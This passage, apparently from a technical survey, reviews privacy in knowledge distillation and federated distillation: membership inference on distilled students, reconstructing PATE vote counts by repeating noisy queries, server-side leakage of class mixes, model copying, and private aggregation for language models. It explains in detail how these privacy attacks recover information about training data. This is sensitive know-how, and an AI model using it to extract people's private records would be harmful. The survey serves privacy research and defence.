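Zhang and colleagues also checked whether students could repeat their teacher's training text word for word. For about 11 per cent of the samples they examined, the student reproduced as many tokens as the teacher did. The types of text that students repeated most, such as classification tasks, were among the hardest for membership inference, while creative writing showed the opposite pattern. Testing only for membership inference can therefore miss text that a student would reveal.

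Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, compared 12 pairs of published teachers and students and found no consistent difference in how easy they were to attack. The student was the easier target in seven of the ten statistically significant differences. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers chose the attacks' thresholds at random, and many of the accuracies were so far below 50 per cent that reversing every guess would have made a much stronger attack. For the BERT models, the members came from books and the non-members from a later collection of instructions, so the attacks may have detected the kind of text instead of membership.

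The strongest evidence came later. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, September 2026) examined whether a distilled student would reveal which records its teacher had been shown. In the form of distillation studied, the student writes answers and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities for them. The teacher also sees a reference answer that the student never sees.

The attack samples eight new answers to a prompt from the student, then compares the student's probability for each token with the highest probability from eight models that never trained on the record. Its average AUC over 15 students was 0.875, against 0.614 for the best earlier attack on each student. When the earlier attacks used the same new answers, the best of them averaged 0.826, so most of the improvement came from examining the student's own text. The attacker must already have the record, the teacher,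 the student's starting model and similar data, which would be hard for an outsider to get but not for the company that runs the training.

### Counting votes by asking again

Noise on the labels limits all of these attacks but makes another one possible. PATE's aggregator draws new noise for every query, so the same photograph can get "cat" one time and "dog" the next. How often each answer appears depends on the votes. Wang, Schuster and colleagues (2022), in *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, used these frequencies to reconstruct vote counts from the answers alone.

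If $H_i$ is the number of votes for class $i$, the probability that class $k$ wins is

$$Q_k(H)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\phi_k(a)\prod_{i\neq k}\Phi_i(a)\,da .$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the density of class $k$'s noisy count, and $\Phi_i(a)$ is the probability that class $i$'s noisy count is below $a$. The attacker submits one input many times, records each class's share of the answers, and searches for the counts $H$ that would produce those shares. The shares depend only on the differences between the counts, so the attacker also needs the number of teachers to recover the counts themselves.

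Suppose 250 teachers vote on a photograph, 200 for cat and 50 for dog, and an attacker submits it 1,000 times. The table shows how well the attacker can estimate cat's lead of 150 votes. The last column gives the worst-case epsilon for the 1,000 answers at a delta of 0.00001.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Expected "dog" answers | Typical error in the estimated lead | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
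| 20 | 0 | the attacker learns only that the lead is large | 13.2 |
| 40 | 4 | about 10 votes | 6.0 |
| 100 | 144 | about 7 votes | 2.2 |
| 400 | 395 | about 23 votes | 0.5 |

With little noise, cat wins every time, and the attacker can't tell a lead of 150 votes from a lead of 200. With more noise, dog sometimes wins, and the attacker can estimate the lead from how often it does. Raising the noise from 40 to 100 therefore makes the estimate more accurate, even though epsilon falls by more than half. With far more noise, cat and dog win almost equally often, and the estimate gets worse again.

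Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in real votes published by Papernot and colleagues. They chose 15 votes on handwritten digits and 15 on house numbers, ranging from strong to weak agreement, and used Gaussian noise of 40. The attacker had to stop at the epsilons of the original experiments, 1.97 for the digits and 4.96 for the house numbers. The average error was 0.11 for the digits, meaning the attacker put about 28 of the 250 teachers' votes in the wrong class, and 0.05 for the house numbers. Guessing that all 250 teachers had agreed would have given errors of 0.28 and 0.11 on the same votes.

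With 10,000 queries per input, the attack's error generally fell as the noise rose from 40 to 100. In a separate test on one house-number vote, the error was highest with almost no noise and rose again at 400. Epsilon did not reliably indicate the danger, since attacks at a low epsilon were often slightly more accurate than attacks at a high one.

### Private training data and confidential votes

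The attack does not break PATE's differential privacy guarantee, which limits how much one teacher's data can change the answers. In the example, a teacher that switches from cat to dog lowers the lead from 150 to 148, a change too small to detect for an attacker whose estimate is off by about 7 votes. The attacker learns that roughly 200 teachers chose cat, which would be just as true without any particular person's data.

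At a noise level of 100, an attacker who repeated a query 48,000 times could reduce the error in the estimated lead to about one vote. If the attacker already knew the other 249 votes, they could then make a good guess at the last one. But the worst-case epsilon would by then be about 20, and an aggregator that enforced a sensible budget would have stopped answering long before. Differential privacy doesn't guarantee that the overall counts stay secret, so a system that needs secret counts has to protect them another way.

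The count can reveal information about the input. Wang and colleagues trained 250 models to predict income from the census records, after removing the columns on education. They expected the models to disagree more often about members of small groups, since each model had seen few of them. Their attack labelled a person as having a PhD whenever fewer than 75 per cent of the models agreed. Three quarters of the people it labelled this way had one, in a test set where half the people had PhDs.

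In the full data, only about 1 per cent of people have a PhD, so a signal of the same strength would be right about 3 times in 100. It would be nearly useless for identifying individuals. Wang and colleagues also ran the whole attack from the noisy answers, with a privacy budget of 1.9, and got similar results, but they tested only 20 people. The attacker must already have a person's record to submit it, so the danger is greatest when a hospital or employer wants to learn one more fact about someone it already has data on.

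In the master's thesis *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, which extends the paper of the same name, Wang (2024) proposes using the reconstructed vote counts for membership inference. If a record was in some teacher's data, more teachers should label it correctly. This is unlikely to work against PATE when each record goes to a single teacher, because the record can then change only one vote, and the attack on digits misplaced about 28. Wang describes the reconstruction in one passage as "entirely breaking any guarantee that differential privacy offers", but elsewhere accepts that the guarantee holds. The abstract also mentions tests with teachers the attacker controls, but no chapter reports them.

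### Limits, stored answers and releasing only the student

A fixed limit on queries, or on total epsilon, stops an attacker from querying until a single teacher's vote becomes visible. Attackers can still reconstruct approximate vote counts, and have done so within PATE's ordinary budgets. A much lower limit would help, but it would also leave the student with too few labels. At a noise level of 100, an attacker with 20 queries would misjudge the lead in the example by about 50 votes. With 640 queries, the number PATE's digit student submitted in 2018, the error would be about 9 votes.

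An aggregator can defend against exact repeats by storing its answer to each input and returning it whenever the input comes back. The attacker then sees only one draw of the noise, and the repeated answers add nothing to the epsilon. But an attacker can change a few pixels each time, so that every input is new to the aggregator while the teachers vote almost exactly as before. Wang suggests grouping inputs that are very close together and limiting the queries in each group. An attacker might then look for inputs that differ widely but that the models treat alike. Wang tests none of these moves in the thesis. Storing answers is also impractical in systems such as CaPC, where the queries are secret.

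Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Private Prediction*, also recommend storing answers, because repeated queries are an efficient way to learn about the training data too. They added one record to a dataset, sometimes with a wrong label, and measured how well an attacker could tell from the noisy answers whether the record was there. Each query takes about 100 million trials, so they simulated the teachers' votes with a statistical model instead of retraining the teachers each time.

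Repeating one query leaked the most in every system tested. When the attacker could submit only ordinary inputs, such as those a student learns from, leakage in PATE was negligible, even with a deliberately mislabelled record. It was higher in CaPC, where each party's data is fixed, because the extra record changes the same teacher's vote every time. PATE shuffles its data among the teachers at random, which makes the effect of one record less predictable. Phones are like CaPC here, since nobody can shuffle their owners' data. Leakage was highest in a system whose teachers were copies of a language model, each with one private example in its prompt.

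Chadha and colleagues' measurements are encouraging for designs that release only the student. Outsiders can't query the teachers in these designs, and the student was trained on only one noisy label per input, so outsiders can't reconstruct votes through repeated queries. The attacks by Jagielski and colleagues remain possible because they need only the student, but noise on the labels limits them however often anyone queries it.

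Whoever trains the student still chooses the teachers' inputs and can submit the same one as often as the budget allows. In Shin's design, the company trains the student, so adding noise would protect individual phones, but the company could still count how many phones' models have learned a given word.

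## 2025 to 2026: federated distillation with soft labels, hard labels and noise

In federated distillation, each device's model is often both a teacher and a student, so there is no single student to release while keeping the teachers private. The devices exchange predictions on shared inputs, learn from the average, and each keep an improved model. The server receives every device's predictions each round unless cryptography, such as the encrypted votes of 2020 and 2021, hides them.

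### How a round works

1. Each device trains its model on its own data.
2. The server picks a batch of public inputs, and every device sends its predictions for them, as probabilities or as logits.
3. The server averages the predictions for each input and sends the averages back.
4. Each device trains on the public inputs with the averages as labels, and the next round begins.

In *Who to Trust?*, Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues (2025) tested the scheme with 20 devices that each held 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, 100 per class. Devices that trained alone reached 42 per cent accuracy, and one round with 5,000 public images raised this to 58 per cent. On a text task, 25 rounds took about 2 megabytes per device, compared with 172 megabytes for five rounds of a method that sends model parameters.

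The number of releases grows with the number of rounds, and each release adds to epsilon. Sun and Lyu (2020), in *Federated Model Distillation with Noise-Free Differential Privacy*, ran 20 rounds of 5,000 public images, so every device answered 100,000 queries.

The rule used earlier for Shin's phones gives the noise needed for $k$ averaged soft labels from $M$ devices. A total $\rho$ of 0.05 (an epsilon of about 1.7) requires a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k/0.05}/M$. With 100,000 labels, this is about $1{,}400/M$, or 140 for the ten devices in Sun and Lyu's experiment. If each device adds its own noise instead, $M$ is 1 and the standard deviation is 1,400, while the probabilities themselves lie between 0 and 1. Sun and Lyu aimed for smaller epsilons and calculated standard deviations between 10,000 and 10 million. With that noise, their models performed close to random guessing.

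### What unprotected predictions reveal

Many systems therefore add no noise. Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, examined three of them from the position of an honest but curious server. The server can estimate how much of each class a device holds. It sends a batch with equal numbers of every class, converts the device's logits to probabilities, and averages them over the batch:

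$$\hat p=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathrm{softmax}(z(x)) .$$

This works because a model favours the classes it saw most often in training. Shi and colleagues trained a network mainly on cats and trucks and showed it 500 photographs of horses. On average, it gave "horse" a probability of 0.57, "cat" 0.22 and "truck" 0.07, so the two common classes came second and third. If the classes are diagnoses, the estimate shows which diseases a hospital mostly treats. A balanced batch is also good for training, so it doesn't look suspicious.

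Shi and colleagues also adapted the likelihood ratio attack, which earlier researchers had used on distilled students, so that the server doesn't need data resembling the device's own. The adapted attack identified members at low false alarm rates. Both attacks generally worked better when the devices held similar mixtures of classes than when their data was very uneven.

### Sampling in place of noise

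Sun and Lyu had proposed a defence without noise. Before the first round, each device draws $k$ of its $n$ records at random and uses only those for the whole of training. If the device may draw the same record more than once, their theorem gives

$$\varepsilon=k\ln\frac{n+1}{n},\qquad \delta=1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^k .$$

Delta is the probability that the device draws a particular record. If it draws without repeats, $\varepsilon=\ln\frac{n+1}{n+1-k}$ and $\delta=k/n$. With or without repeats, epsilon and delta do not depend on the number of queries, so they are the same for 100,000 predictions as for one.

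The table shows the results with ten devices. The letters are handwritten, and the photographs come from six classes of CIFAR-100. The epsilons follow from the theorem. Sun and Lyu's own table has 0.43 in place of 1.0, apparently because they used logarithms to base 10.

| Data | Records on each device | Records drawn | Epsilon | Delta | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 2,880 | 60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 88.1% |
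| Letters | 2,880 | 300 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 93.6% |
| Letters | 2,880 | 2,880 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 96.6% |
| Photographs | 300 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 81.6% |
| Photographs | 300 | 120 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 83.6% |
| Photographs | 300 | 300 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 87.4% |

Without a privacy measure, the accuracies were 96.2 per cent for the letters and 86.9 per cent for the photographs, so the method seems not to reduce accuracy. This is because the deltas are too large. Delta should be far below $1/n$, but here it equals $1/n$ even if a device trains on a single record. At a delta of 0.63, the guarantee would still hold if an attacker identified 63 per cent of the training records without a false alarm.

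The proof treats the drawn records as the output. A device that published 300 of its 2,880 letters would therefore satisfy the theorem, with an epsilon and a delta of about 0.10. Further predictions add nothing to the privacy loss only because the analysis already counts the drawn records as public. Records that the device never draws are completely protected, and drawing 60 letters can be enough for 88 per cent accuracy when the models have already trained on similar labelled data. But the method does not protect a person whose record is among those 60.

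### One round of rounded, noisy predictions

Gong and co-authors reduced the number of rounds to one. In *Preserving Privacy in Federated Learning with Ensemble Cross-Domain Knowledge Distillation* (Gong, Sharma and colleagues), presented at the AAAI conference in 2022, the devices finish training on their own data, predict each public input once, and have no further part in the process. A central student then trains on the combined logits:

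$$\hat z^c=\sum_k \omega_k^c\,Q(z_k^c)+\mathrm{Lap}\!\left(\tfrac1\gamma\right).$$

Here $z_k^c$ is device $k$'s logit for class $c$, $Q$ rounds it to one of 200 levels, and $\omega_k^c$ is the device's share of all training examples of that class. Laplace noise of scale 1 is added once, after the sum, so whoever computes the sum sees each device's logits.

With 20 devices and moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data, the student reached 81.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.4 per cent for FedMD, a 2019 system that uses many rounds, and 78.6 per cent for parameter averaging. The devices sent 0.078 gigabytes in total, compared with 6.24 for FedMD and 58 for parameter averaging. When the classes were very unevenly spread, the single-round method reached 65.5 per cent, below FedMD's 69.2.

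Gong and colleagues claim stronger privacy than earlier methods but calculate no epsilon, and a rough estimate suggests that it would be very large. Suppose that the largest logit is 10 in magnitude and all 20 devices have equal weights. One device can then move each combined logit by $2\times10/20=1$, which is the scale of the noise, so each logit has an epsilon of 1. Ten classes and 50,000 public images make 500,000 logits, so the epsilons add up to 500,000. The stronger composition rule roughly halves this. Rounding doesn't help, because it is not random. Using a single round reduces the number of releases, but the server still receives a label for every public image, whereas PATE's student needed only a few hundred or a few thousand labels in total.

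### Sharing only hard labels

*Little is Enough* (Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues, AAAI 2025) kept the repeated rounds but reduced what each device sends. In its method, federated co-training, a device sends only its model's top-ranked class for each public input. The server takes a majority vote, and every device adds the public inputs, with the winning labels, to its training data until the next vote replaces those labels. The method works with decision trees and other models that cannot learn from soft labels. On a clothing-image task, each device sent about 12 kilobytes per round, compared with 2.6 megabytes for parameter averaging.

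They tested five devices with similar data and measured leakage by the AUC of membership inference, where 0.5 is random guessing.

| What the devices share | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUC | House-number accuracy | House-number AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels (co-training) | 77% | 0.52 | 91% | 0.53 |
| Hard labels with noise | 76% | 0.51 | 86% | 0.53 |
| Soft labels | 70% | 0.61 | 73% | 0.59 |
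| Model parameters | 77% | 0.73 | 91% | 0.71 |
| Votes for a separate student (PATE) | 69% | 0.60 | 87% | 0.58 |

Hard labels leaked less than soft ones and lost no accuracy. Sun and Lyu had also found almost no difference in accuracy between the two. The leakage figures are averages over all records, which can hide a few that are easy to identify, as Abourayya and colleagues acknowledge. PATE's student also learns only from winning classes, yet its AUC was 0.60, so something other than the type of label must account for part of the gap between 0.60 and 0.52.

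Majority voting works less well when each device knows only a few classes. In a test with ten devices and extremely uneven data, co-training reached 63 per cent accuracy, soft labels 56 per cent and parameter averaging 73 per cent. Requiring a 90 per cent majority instead of a simple one raised co-training's accuracy to 74 per cent. With CIFAR-10 photographs on the devices, accuracy also fell from 77 to 65 per cent when the public images came from CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10.

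The noisy version has a stated epsilon of 0.1, which would be very strong privacy. Each device writes its labels as a table of zeros and ones, with one row per image, and randomly flips entries before sending it. The amount of flipping depends on how many entries can change when one training record changes. Abourayya and colleagues estimated this number by trying 100 neighbouring datasets, and the largest change was about 3,000 entries. A guarantee has to cover every neighbouring dataset, so they also give a worst case, in which all 50,000 labels change and epsilon is 5/3. But changing a label from cat to dog alters two entries, so the worst case is 100,000 entries and an epsilon of about 3.3. The theorem covers only one of the many releases made during training.

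The reported accuracy is also hard to reconcile with this much noise. An epsilon that holds for every possible change in a device's labels limits how much information the noisy table can carry about them. At an epsilon of 3.3, the limit is $3.3/\ln 2$, or about 4.8 bits. Identifying one of ten classes takes 3.3 bits, so a device's noisy table for 50,000 images could convey the class of about one image. Either the experiments used less noise than the theorem requires, or the devices reached their accuracy mostly without help from that round's labels. This calculation does not affect the results without noise.

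### Copying a device's model, and shifting one logit

A server can also use the predictions to train a copy of a device's model. *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents one such attack, called AdaMSA. For each public input, AdaMSA averages the device's logits from the latest round and the three before it, with slightly more weight on recent rounds, and trains the copy to match this average. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's design and doesn't choose the inputs.

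In the main test, ten devices each held 1,000 images of house numbers. Public images came either from the same collection or from CIFAR-10, an unrelated dataset.

| Protection | Accuracy of the device's model | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| None, public images of house numbers | 71.1% | 71.3% |
| Unrelated public images | 53.6% | 53.8% |
| A single round | 63.4% | 62.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 65.9% | 65.6% |
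| Laplace noise | 65.2% | 67.6% |

The copy was about as good as the original in every row. Wan and colleagues measure lost privacy by the copy's accuracy, since an attacker who has the model can then use attacks that require it. But the test doesn't show whether the copy reveals anything about the particular 1,000 images on one device. All ten devices had similar data, so a student trained on the server's ordinary averages would probably have classified house numbers just as well, and distillation is meant to produce an accurate model from predictions.

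In each round, the FedLP defence adds noise to the logits of a single class. The device draws one random number from a Gaussian distribution and tries adding it to the logits of each class in turn. It uses its own model from the previous round to estimate for which class this would most disturb an attacker's training, then adds the number to that class's logit for every public input.

Wan and colleagues prove that, for small noise, the expected disturbance is at least as large as if the device had spread noise of the same expected total size over all the classes. They also prove that the expected distortion of the labels, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most $\sigma^2/4$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Neither result is a differential privacy guarantee, and Wan and colleagues do not claim one.

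FedLP could not satisfy a useful differential privacy guarantee. It shifts the logits of one class and sends the rest from the device without any noise. Someone able to reproduce the device's training with and without a certain record could compare the results with those exact logits and tell whether the record had been used. The shift adds little protection because it is the same for every input, so it cancels when the server subtracts one input's logit for that class from another's.

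The measured trade-off is also poor. At one setting, the copy's accuracy fell to 61 per cent, but the device's own model lost about 12 points and dropped to 59 per cent. In the test where public and private images were both handwritten characters, FedLP lost about 8 points less accuracy than ordinary Gaussian or Laplace noise when the copy's accuracy was 70 per cent. Co-training's hard labels did not measurably reduce accuracy, although no experiment has compared them directly with AdaMSA.

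### Noisy features from three hospitals

*CANAL* (Butt, Feng and Tian, September 2026) returned to a trusted aggregator and Gaussian noise. Three hospitals each train a model that outlines tumours or polyps in medical images. A fourth hospital, which wants to learn from them, supplies images that don't need protection. Each of the three models processes these images once, and the hospitals send the aggregator features, which are the values from a middle layer of the network, instead of final predictions.

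The layer has many channels, each a small grid of numbers. The aggregator scales every channel to a length of at most 1, averages over the $K$ hospitals, and adds noise. Replacing one patient changes one hospital's model, so a channel of the average can move by at most $2/K$, or about 0.67 for three hospitals. The fourth hospital's student model learns to reproduce the noisy features while also training on that hospital's own labelled images.

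Butt and colleagues introduce a new way to divide the noise among channels. They measure a channel's importance, $s_c$, by how strongly small changes in it affect the error, and prove that the noise does the least damage when its standard deviation is proportional to $s_c^{-1/4}$. A channel 16 times as important as another therefore gets noise with half the standard deviation. Because the importance scores come from models trained on private data, the method uses 5 per cent of the privacy budget to add noise to the scores, and another 10 per cent for the limits used in scaling. It releases only the most important tenth of the channels.

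The table gives Dice scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and true outlines, with 100 for a perfect match. The first number in each cell is for equal noise on all channels, and the second is for CANAL.

| Images | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 2 | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | 69.4 / 70.8 | 73.1 / 73.6 | 74.2 / 75.2 | 73.7 / 75.0 |
| Breast ultrasound | 59.8 / 61.4 | 63.0 / 64.3 | 65.6 / 66.6 | 66.2 / 67.0 |
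| Skin lesions | 82.8 / 83.1 | 83.8 / 84.2 | 84.6 / 84.8 | 83.9 / 84.5 |

CANAL was better in every cell, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. It is less clear how much the other hospitals' features contributed. Even if the aggregator released only one channel, epsilon 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 3.5 at every grid position, while the whole channel, taken as a vector, has a length of at most 1. The student probably learned mostly from its own labelled images, but the comparison includes no student trained on those alone.

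The privacy guarantee is also weaker than the stated epsilons suggest. Butt and colleagues argue that each patient contributes to only one release because noise is added to each image's features once, instead of in every training step. This would be true if the images released were the patients' own. But in the three-hospital design, each patient influences a model that processes every image from the fourth hospital. With 1,000 such images, the composition rule raises a stated epsilon of 1 to about 46, and 8 to about 1,100. Hiding a patient across all 1,000 images would require noise about 30 times larger.

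Noise did stop the attacks tested. For skin lesions, membership inference on the features had an AUC of 1.0 without noise and about 0.50 at epsilons of 2 and 8. A second attack tried to reconstruct an image from its features, and noise reduced its similarity score from 0.65 to below 0.04. The reconstruction test is weak evidence that the three hospitals' patients are protected, because the features describe the fourth hospital's images, which that hospital already has.

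### Weighting devices by confidence

Plain averages suffer when devices hold different classes. A phone that has seen only cats and dogs still has to predict something for a photograph of a ship, and its guess counts as much as that of a phone that knows ships. Kovalchuk and colleagues give each device a weight that depends on the input. The device fits a simple statistical model to the logits it produces on labelled private data, and the server uses it to calculate how typical the device's logits for a public input are. If $\ell_i(x)$ is the logarithm of that likelihood, the weight is

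$$w_i(x)=\frac{e^{\tau\ell_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{\tau\ell_j(x)}} .$$

With $\tau=0$ all the weights are equal. A larger $\tau$ gives more weight to devices whose logits look familiar. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 devices.

| Classes on each device | Equal weights | Confidence weights, $\tau=1$ | Confidence weights, $\tau=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.7% | 39.5% | 38.3% |
| 3 | 41.9% | 59.4% | 61.0% |
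| 5 | 65.3% | 69.0% | 71.4% |
| 9 | 75.4% | 73.2% | 75.0% |

The gain is 17 to 19 points when devices hold two or three classes, and it disappears when they hold nine. Phones are probably closer to having two or three.

These weights are a problem for differential privacy. Write the weighted average as $wq+(1-w)r$, where $q$ is one device's soft label, $w$ is its weight, and $r$ is the weighted average of all the other devices. If that device's data changes, $q$ and $w$ may both change, but $r$ stays the same. The average then moves by

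$$w(q-r)-w'(q'-r) ,$$

which has a Euclidean length of at most $\sqrt2\,w_{\max}$, where $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight the device could have. With equal weights, $w_{\max}$ is $1/M$, which gives the familiar $\sqrt2/M$. With 20 devices that is 0.07.

Confidence weights have no such limit. If one device's $\ell$ exceeds everyone else's by 5, its weight at $\tau=1$ is 0.89 instead of 0.05. At $\tau=0.25$ the weight is only 0.16, but a lead of 20 gives 0.89 again. The worst case for the average is therefore close to 1.41, so the noise would have to be 20 times larger than for equal weights. An aggregator could clip every $\ell$ to a fixed range before computing the weights. With $\tau=1$ and a range of width 2, no device's weight could exceed 0.28, and the noise would be about 5.6 times larger than for equal weights.

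Any weighting that helps will require some extra noise. When 20 devices each hold two of ten classes, about four devices hold any given class. The ideal weight for each of those four is then about a quarter, five times the equal weight, so the noise must also be five times as large. Gong's class-count weights also require more noise, since a device that holds all the examples of a class gets a weight of 1 for it. Mühl and colleagues' weights for different privacy budgets also give some devices more influence, but they are fixed in advance and do not depend on the private records.

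Kovalchuk and colleagues do not claim differential privacy. In every round, their devices also send the server the statistical model itself, which has one component for each class the device holds. The server can therefore identify those classes without the attack of Shi and colleagues.

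## 2023 to 2026: language models and other rich outputs

PATE's teachers chose among at most 150 classes, and each input had one right answer. A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and several choices may be equally good. Several of the experiments below use GPT-2, a small model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

Suppose 1,000 teachers continue the sentence "For breakfast I had", and 20 foods are equally likely. Each food gets about 50 votes. The aggregator adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 40 to the count of every token in the vocabulary. On average, the highest noisy count is about 125 among the 20 foods and about 170 among the 50,000 or so tokens that no teacher chose, only because there are so many of those tokens. The winner is therefore usually a word that makes no sense. An aggregator with the consensus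 threshold from 2018 would leave nearly all such queries unanswered.

Even when noisy voting picks the token with the most votes, it distorts the text. If 1,000 teachers give "toast" a probability of 0.3 and "porridge" 0.15, "toast" gets about 300 votes and "porridge" about 150, so "toast" wins almost every time. A student trained on these answers learns to give "porridge" a probability near zero. Each token is also a separate release, so a single page of text uses up hundreds of the answers that the privacy budget allows.

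### Noise on the averaged distribution

*SeqPATE* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) replaced the vote with an average of soft labels. The aggregator adds Gaussian noise to every entry of the average, sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest. The sensitivity is the usual one for soft labels and does not depend on the size of the vocabulary.

The size of the vocabulary matters for the rescaling, however. If the noise on each averaged entry has a standard deviation of 0.001, the noise left after the aggregator sets negative entries to zero averages about 0.0004 per entry. Over 50,000 entries this adds up to 20, while the real probabilities add up to 1, so only about 5 per cent of the rescaled label comes from the teachers. With 50 entries, the leftover noise adds up to 0.02.

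Tian and colleagues therefore keep only the tokens to which the student gives high probability, such as its top 50. The filter adds nothing to epsilon, because the student has learned only from public text and noisy labels. In the first ten batches of training, the student's top 50 already contained the next word of the training text 94 per cent of the time. But one purpose of Shin's design was to teach the server new words, and the filter removes a word from the label if the student gives it very low probability, even when every teacher has learned it.

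The number of queries is a harder limit. By the formula used for Shin's phones, 2,000 teachers can label only 2,000 tokens at an epsilon of about 1.7 if the noise on each entry stays at 0.1. SeqPATE saves queries by having a general language model generate the training text in advance, so the teachers only label it. The teachers also label only the positions where the student ranks the text's next word too low, and the student learns the easier words from the text alone.

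SeqPATE can also protect a phrase that one person has written many times, such as an address. In ordinary private training, the privacy loss grows with the number of times the phrase occurs. If all of one person's text goes to a single teacher, the phrase can change only that teacher's output, however often it occurs. Data on phones is already divided this way, except when several people have the same phrase.

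Speech recognition has a similar problem, because a recogniser produces one distribution for each short slice of sound. In *An Experimental Study on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensemble Learning* (2022), Yang, Chen and colleagues divided 800 hours of recorded English among 15 teachers, added noise to the teachers' outputs, and trained students on another 160 hours. At an epsilon of 10, the best student got 11.32 per cent of words wrong with Gaussian noise and 16.88 per cent with Laplace noise, compared with 7.79 per cent without noise.

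The stated epsilon probably doesn't cover every slice. Even at ten slices a second, 160 hours contain 5.8 million slices. With 15 teachers, the worst-case rule would require noise with a standard deviation above 100 on probabilities between 0 and 1, which is too much for any student to learn from.

### A yes-or-no question in place of text

Song and colleagues avoided the large vocabulary by having the teachers classify text that another model had written. GPT-3.5, which had no access to the private records, wrote medical notes for 40 specialties. Each teacher was trained to distinguish real private notes from GPT-3.5's. For each synthetic note, the aggregator summed the teachers' probabilities for "private" and "public" and added Gaussian noise to both sums, scaled to the usual sensitivity of at most $\sqrt2$. It then gave the student the label with the higher noisy sum. The student could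 then select realistic notes from any number of new ones with no further privacy loss.

The table shows how accurately a classifier identified the specialty of real notes after training on 3,750 notes from different sources.

| Training notes | Epsilon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Private notes, no privacy protection | none | 36.7% |
| Private notes, noisy training | 4 | 31.4% |
| GPT-3.5's notes, no use of private data | 0 | 34.8% |
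| GPT-3.5's notes, selected with Gaussian noise | 4 | 37.2% |
| GPT-3.5's notes, selected with Laplace noise | 4 | 33.5% |

Selection with Gaussian noise did slightly better than training on the private notes. Song and colleagues attribute this to the variety of GPT-3.5's writing. The private data accounted for only the difference between 34.8 and 37.2 per cent. The test set had about 1,250 notes, so chance could move each figure by more than a point.

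The privacy accounting is doubtful too. The published analysis bounds the change in the labels for one synthetic note, then adds the privacy loss from separately estimating how common each specialty is. Song and colleagues found that noise had little effect once there were 20 teachers. But labeling 1,000 notes at an epsilon of 4 would require noise with a standard deviation of nearly 60, while the two sums can differ by at most 20. Either the student learned from only a few labels, or the stated epsilon does not cover all of them.

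### Teachers that share random numbers

*Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the vote but changes how teachers choose their tokens. If each teacher draws its next token separately, even identical teachers can disagree. Hot PATE instead gives all the teachers the same random numbers, one number $u_j$ for each token $j$, drawn from an exponential distribution. Each teacher votes for the token with the largest $p_j/u_j$, where $p_j$ is the probability it assigns to token $j$.

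Taken alone, each teacher still picks every token with exactly the probability it gives that token, but similar teachers now tend to vote the same way. Suppose 500 teachers give "tea" a probability of 0.6 and "coffee" 0.4, while another 500 give each word 0.5. A teacher in the first group votes for tea if $u_{tea}/u_{coffee}$ is below $0.6/0.4=1.5$, and a teacher in the second group does so if the ratio is below 1.

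| $u_{tea}/u_{coffee}$ | Probability | Votes for tea | Votes for coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 50% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Between 1 and 1.5 | 10% | 500 | 500 |
| Above 1.5 | 40% | 0 | 1,000 |

The vote is unanimous nine times out of ten, and in those cases noise of 40 cannot change the winner. Coffee wins 45 per cent of the time, which equals the teachers' average probability for it. If each teacher drew separately, the count would be about 550 to 450 against coffee, and coffee would win only about 6 per cent of the time.

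Cohen and colleagues give the probability that any two teachers' votes match as $(1-d)/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the teachers' probabilities. In the example $d$ is 0.1, so the formula gives 0.82. The table shows a match in 90 per cent of cases, so the formula underestimates the match rate here. Separate draws would match half the time.

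When teachers sample with shared random numbers, their votes also distinguish cases that have the same average. A token with an average probability of 0.01 across 1,000 teachers could have that probability for every teacher, or be nearly certain for only ten of them. If all the teachers have the same distribution, they all vote for the token in about one draw out of 100, and it wins easily. If only ten teachers know the token, it gets about ten votes in every draw, and the noise hides them. The student can therefore learn words that everybody uses occasionally, but not a name that only a few teachers know.

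The change does not weaken the privacy guarantee. For any fixed set of shared numbers, a teacher's vote depends only on that teacher's own probabilities. Changing one teacher's data therefore changes at most one vote, so the aggregator can add the same noise as before.

In one experiment, 512 teachers wrote new instructions together. Each teacher was a copy of the language model Llama 3.1 8B with ten private instructions in its prompt. When the teachers chose tokens using shared random numbers, the most popular token consistently had at least about 60 per cent of the votes and led the runner-up by more than 40 per cent of the teachers. When each teacher drew separately, the most popular token often had less than 20 per cent of the votes if many continuations were suitable.

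In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues asked teachers to name a number from a list. The 10,000 prompts each listed the same 100 numbers in a different order, plus one private number. When the teachers sampled their answers using shared random numbers, 20 per cent of votes went to answers that passed a threshold of 2,000 votes. When they sampled separately, the threshold had to fall to 250 for the same result.

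These experiments measured vote counts, which stand in for privacy because a count can survive only noise smaller than itself. They did not train a student or report an epsilon for finished text. The theory is promising for long texts, though. If the winner always leads by 40 per cent of the teachers, a method from *Model-Agnostic Private Learning* can produce $m$ tokens when the number of teachers $n$ satisfies

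$$0.4\,n\;\ge\;\frac{32\sqrt2}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{4m}{\delta}\,\sqrt{\ln\frac{2}{\delta}} .$$

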